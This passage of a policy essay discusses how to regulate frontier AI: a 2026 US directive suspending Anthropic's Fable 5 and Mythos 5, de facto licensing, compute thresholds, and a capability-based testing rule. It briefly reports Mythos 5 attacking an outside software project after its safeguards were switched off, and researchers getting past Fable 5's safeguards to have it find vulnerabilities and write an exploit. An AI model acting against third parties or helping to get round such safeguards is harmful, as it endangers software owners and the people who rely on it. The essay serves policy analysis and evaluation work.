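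The SAFE AI Act draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This rule fits the difference between answering and acting. If Mythos 5's attack on the outside software project had succeeded, for example, its victims might have had a claim against Anthropic without proving that the company was careless. A solver's maker would face no such claim, because a solver takes no actions. But the rule would do little about misuse, because the harm is intended when a person deliberately uses a model to plan an attack. It might also be hard to apply when, as in the Mythos 5 case, somebody other than the developer had set the task and switched off the safeguards.

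### The June 2026 directive

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework for government review of the most capable models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the Amazon report.

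On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model (Kahn 2026). American export law can treat sharing technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered foreign nationals in the country, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and kept its other models available.

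The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company called the technique narrow and the flaws minor. It said that if the government recalled every company's models over such findings, nearly all new releases would stop.

Anthropic later tested eight other models on the same flaws. Several less capable ones could find them, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All eight could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if it is right, the technique gave an attacker almost no extra capability, and the directive removed a model for something that customers of Anthropic's competitors could still do.

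The government relented in stages. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export the models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The classifier that Anthropic had added to block the Amazon technique also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to future models and their safeguards.

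### Whether this amounts to licensing

In the June order, Trump denied creating any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that his administration created one anyway, because no company could treat a government request as optional after what happened to Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

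Critics on the right reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the system involuntary licensing in practice and complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to qualify. The James Madison Institute argues that the government doesn't need coercive powers, because Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models since 2024.

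For 18 days, exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 required a licence. The evidence of such a requirement is weaker for other companies, since OpenAI agreed to a request and we don't know what would have happened if it had refused. But the threat was credible enough that a company would have to consider it when deciding when to launch a model. An ordinary licensing system at least has published criteria and a right of appeal, whereas the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it.

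According to Just Security, the order could not lawfully have created a licensing system without statutory authority. The Commerce Department got around this by using export law, which is about foreigners and so was poorly suited to a worry about anyone who could trick the model. An American attacker would have kept access under the order as written.

The motives are also in dispute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration may have been continuing its feud with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. But makers of older tools can face sudden controls too. In 2025 the Commerce Department imposed licence requirements on chip-design companies by letter, then withdrew them within weeks. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, under a statute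 with a fair and transparent process.

### Compute thresholds

The EU, California and New York all use the amount of computing in training, or compute, as a first test of which models deserve attention. Developers can estimate it in advance. For each word or piece of a word in the training text, training takes about six operations per parameter. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion pieces of text therefore needs about

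6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations,

which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the best defence of this approach. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and the amount of compute can be measured objectively and checked by outsiders afterwards. Because large training runs cost millions of dollars, a threshold also exempts universities and small companies. Tests of dangerous abilities measure risk more directly, but developers can only run them once the model exists, and evaluators have no standard method. The article therefore recommends using compute to decide which models to examine, and tests to decide what to do about them.

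A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model that is specialised, because such a model may need little compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked, set a threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. A threshold can also miss a general model that developers improve after its main training. According to the article, methods for doing this can have the same effect as 5 to 30 times more training compute, and laws differ on whether to count the compute these methods use.

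Another problem is that algorithms improve. The article cites an estimate that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. If that rate held from October 2023, when Biden signed his order, to December 2026, there were just over four doublings. A model that needed 10^26 operations at the start would need about 5 × 10^24 at the end, below even the EU's limit.

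A December statement from Anthropic suggests that this concern is not only theoretical. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many used far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that these totals include the later stages of training. A commenter there pointed out that Fable and Mythos may still have exceeded 10^26, since McCandlish wrote only of most models.

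California's threshold may therefore miss many of the models its lawmakers had in mind. Anthropic is probably still subject to SB 53 if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but it doesn't have to publish the law's report for a new model below it. Most of the Claude models could still be above the EU's threshold, though McCandlish's figure isn't enough to tell. The Chamber of Commerce predicted in 2024 that a threshold like California's would be obsolete within a year. That was too early, but the Chamber was right that it would become less useful.

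The old speed limits for computers became outdated in a different way, because faster chips pushed harmless desktop machines over them. Cheaper computing could likewise push more harmless models over an AI threshold. But better algorithms also let dangerous models fall below it, so regulators may have to lower the threshold, which means regulating more developers. 3OHA's *Export controls on strategic computing* (2026) recounts how American policy on computers shifted from the speed of the machine towards its user and purpose. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law, but only California's legislature can change the one in SB 53.

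Regulators could measure the model's performance instead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This accounts for better algorithms, which reach a lower loss with the same compute. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how well they attack a computer network.

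### The three premises applied to frontier models

The test that Goodman and his co-authors designed for controls on fast computers also works for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Its first premise is that an important problem must require the technology. Finding the flaws in the Amazon report does not meet this premise, because weaker models could find them. Carrying out a long attack on a company network met it in April 2026, when Mythos Preview did far better than any other model in AISI's simulation, but GPT-5.5 could soon finish the simulation too. The premise tends to hold for the newest abilities, but only until other models catch up.

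Next, the people of concern must have the expertise to use the technology. This condition used to narrow controls a great deal, since a fast computer was of little use to a country without weapons scientists. A language model supplies some of that expertise, so more countries and individuals meet the condition, at least for work on a computer. Many people still don't meet it for laboratory work, where models have helped novices much less in trials.

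The last premise, that a government can keep the technology from those people, is the weakest. An American company can refuse customers and guard its weights, but Chinese companies publish models that are only months behind. If the gap is six months, controls on American models keep a new ability from a determined user for about six months. That delay can still help a lot if defenders use it to repair their software, but it helps much less against a biological threat that would take years to prepare for.

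Governments can try to widen the gap by restricting chips. Besides its rule for foreign data centres, BIS now requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. But such controls are harder to enforce when models need less compute. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 10,000 of them would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations and 29 days to perform 10^25. backslashN worries that developers could soon train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

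BIS used the same November rule to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 and nobody had enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights, as American export rules exempt published open-source solvers, so it would not have affected the models that are hardest to control.

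### A rule that names no method

If danger depends on what a tool can do, a law could leave out machine learning altogether. SB 1047's definition of hazardous capabilities comes close, once one removes the words "covered model". A simple version might read:

> A supplier must test a software tool before release, and reduce the risks it finds, if the tool (a) raises the share of novices who complete a safe stand-in for a mass-casualty attack by at least 10 percentage points, compared with novices who have everything except this tool and others that this rule covers; or (b) can succeed, given only a goal, in at least one in ten attempts at a serious crime that would take a skilled person at least eight hours.

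The numbers are only illustrations. The comparison in clause (a) follows SB 53 in leaving rival models out of the baseline. Otherwise each new model could escape the rule by being only slightly more helpful than the last, and risk could build up in small steps. Anthropic's proposed scale for judging ways around safeguards does count weaker AI models as existing tools. That makes sense for deciding how urgently to block one technique, but not for a legal test.

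| Tool | Does it help novices enough? | Does it act on its own? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solver | No, because a novice can't write the formulas | No | No |
| Finite element simulator | No, because a novice can't set it up or build the result | No | No |
| Protein-design model | Probably not, because the user needs a laboratory and the skill to use it | No | Probably not |
| Frontier agent | It depends on the stand-in task | Yes, going by AISI's simulated network attack | Yes |

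The rule would also cover the hypothetical solver that quickly solves any SAT problem, if the stand-in tasks included an attack on encrypted systems that many lives depend on. Once somebody had published the formulas for breaking common ciphers, a novice with that solver could do great damage. But clause (b) might also cover some automated products that companies use to test their own networks, though it would be fair to ask the makers of those products to check who is buying.

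The main gap in a rule about uplift for novices is that it leaves out skilled users. A missile laboratory gains a lot from a simulator, and a state weapons programme might gain from a protein-design model, but neither is a novice. Adding a clause about uplift for experts would extend the rule to the crash simulators that car makers use, since the same programs help weapons engineers, and would put duties on vendors that can't see what their customers are simulating. Controls on particular customers suit such simulators better. Protein-design models are a harder case because many are free to download, so there may be no customer to check. A separate rule for the riskiest of these models, based on what they can design, would fill part of the gap.

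Clause (a) would be difficult to apply even to language models. An official who relied on the largest laboratory trial would have judged the models harmless, but models helped novices a great deal with biology problems on a computer. The official who chose the stand-in task would therefore largely decide which tools the law covered.

The trials would also have to be large. If 5% of novices succeed without a tool and 15% succeed with it, researchers would need about 140 people in each group, or 280 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. That is nearly twice the size of the laboratory trial, which took eight weeks. No company could repeat such a study for every new model or every new version of a spreadsheet.

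A practical rule therefore needs an easy way to decide which tools to test. It could exempt any tool that neither takes requests in ordinary language nor operates other software. That would exempt solvers, simulators and most small programs based on what they do, not how their makers built them. But it would also exempt the imaginary solver, unless the regulator could select a tool for testing when there was evidence of danger, as the European Commission can with models below its threshold. For language models, the regulator could use a compute threshold, but would need to update it often. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed instead, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), to regulate companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development. A company couldn't avoid such regulation by making its training more efficient, but a small firm with a dangerous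 model could fall outside it.

Somebody would still have to measure the danger. Developers know their models best but lose money when they find a danger. CAISI and AISI are more independent, but they rely on companies for access. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the June order laid some of the groundwork by calling for a government benchmark for when a model becomes dangerous. Evaluators should test a hosted model as customers get it, with its safeguards on, and also try to get past those safeguards. They should test a downloadable model with its safeguards removed, because users can remove them. An American regulator could not make a Chinese company run these tests before publishing a model, but it could require them of American companies that host the model for others.
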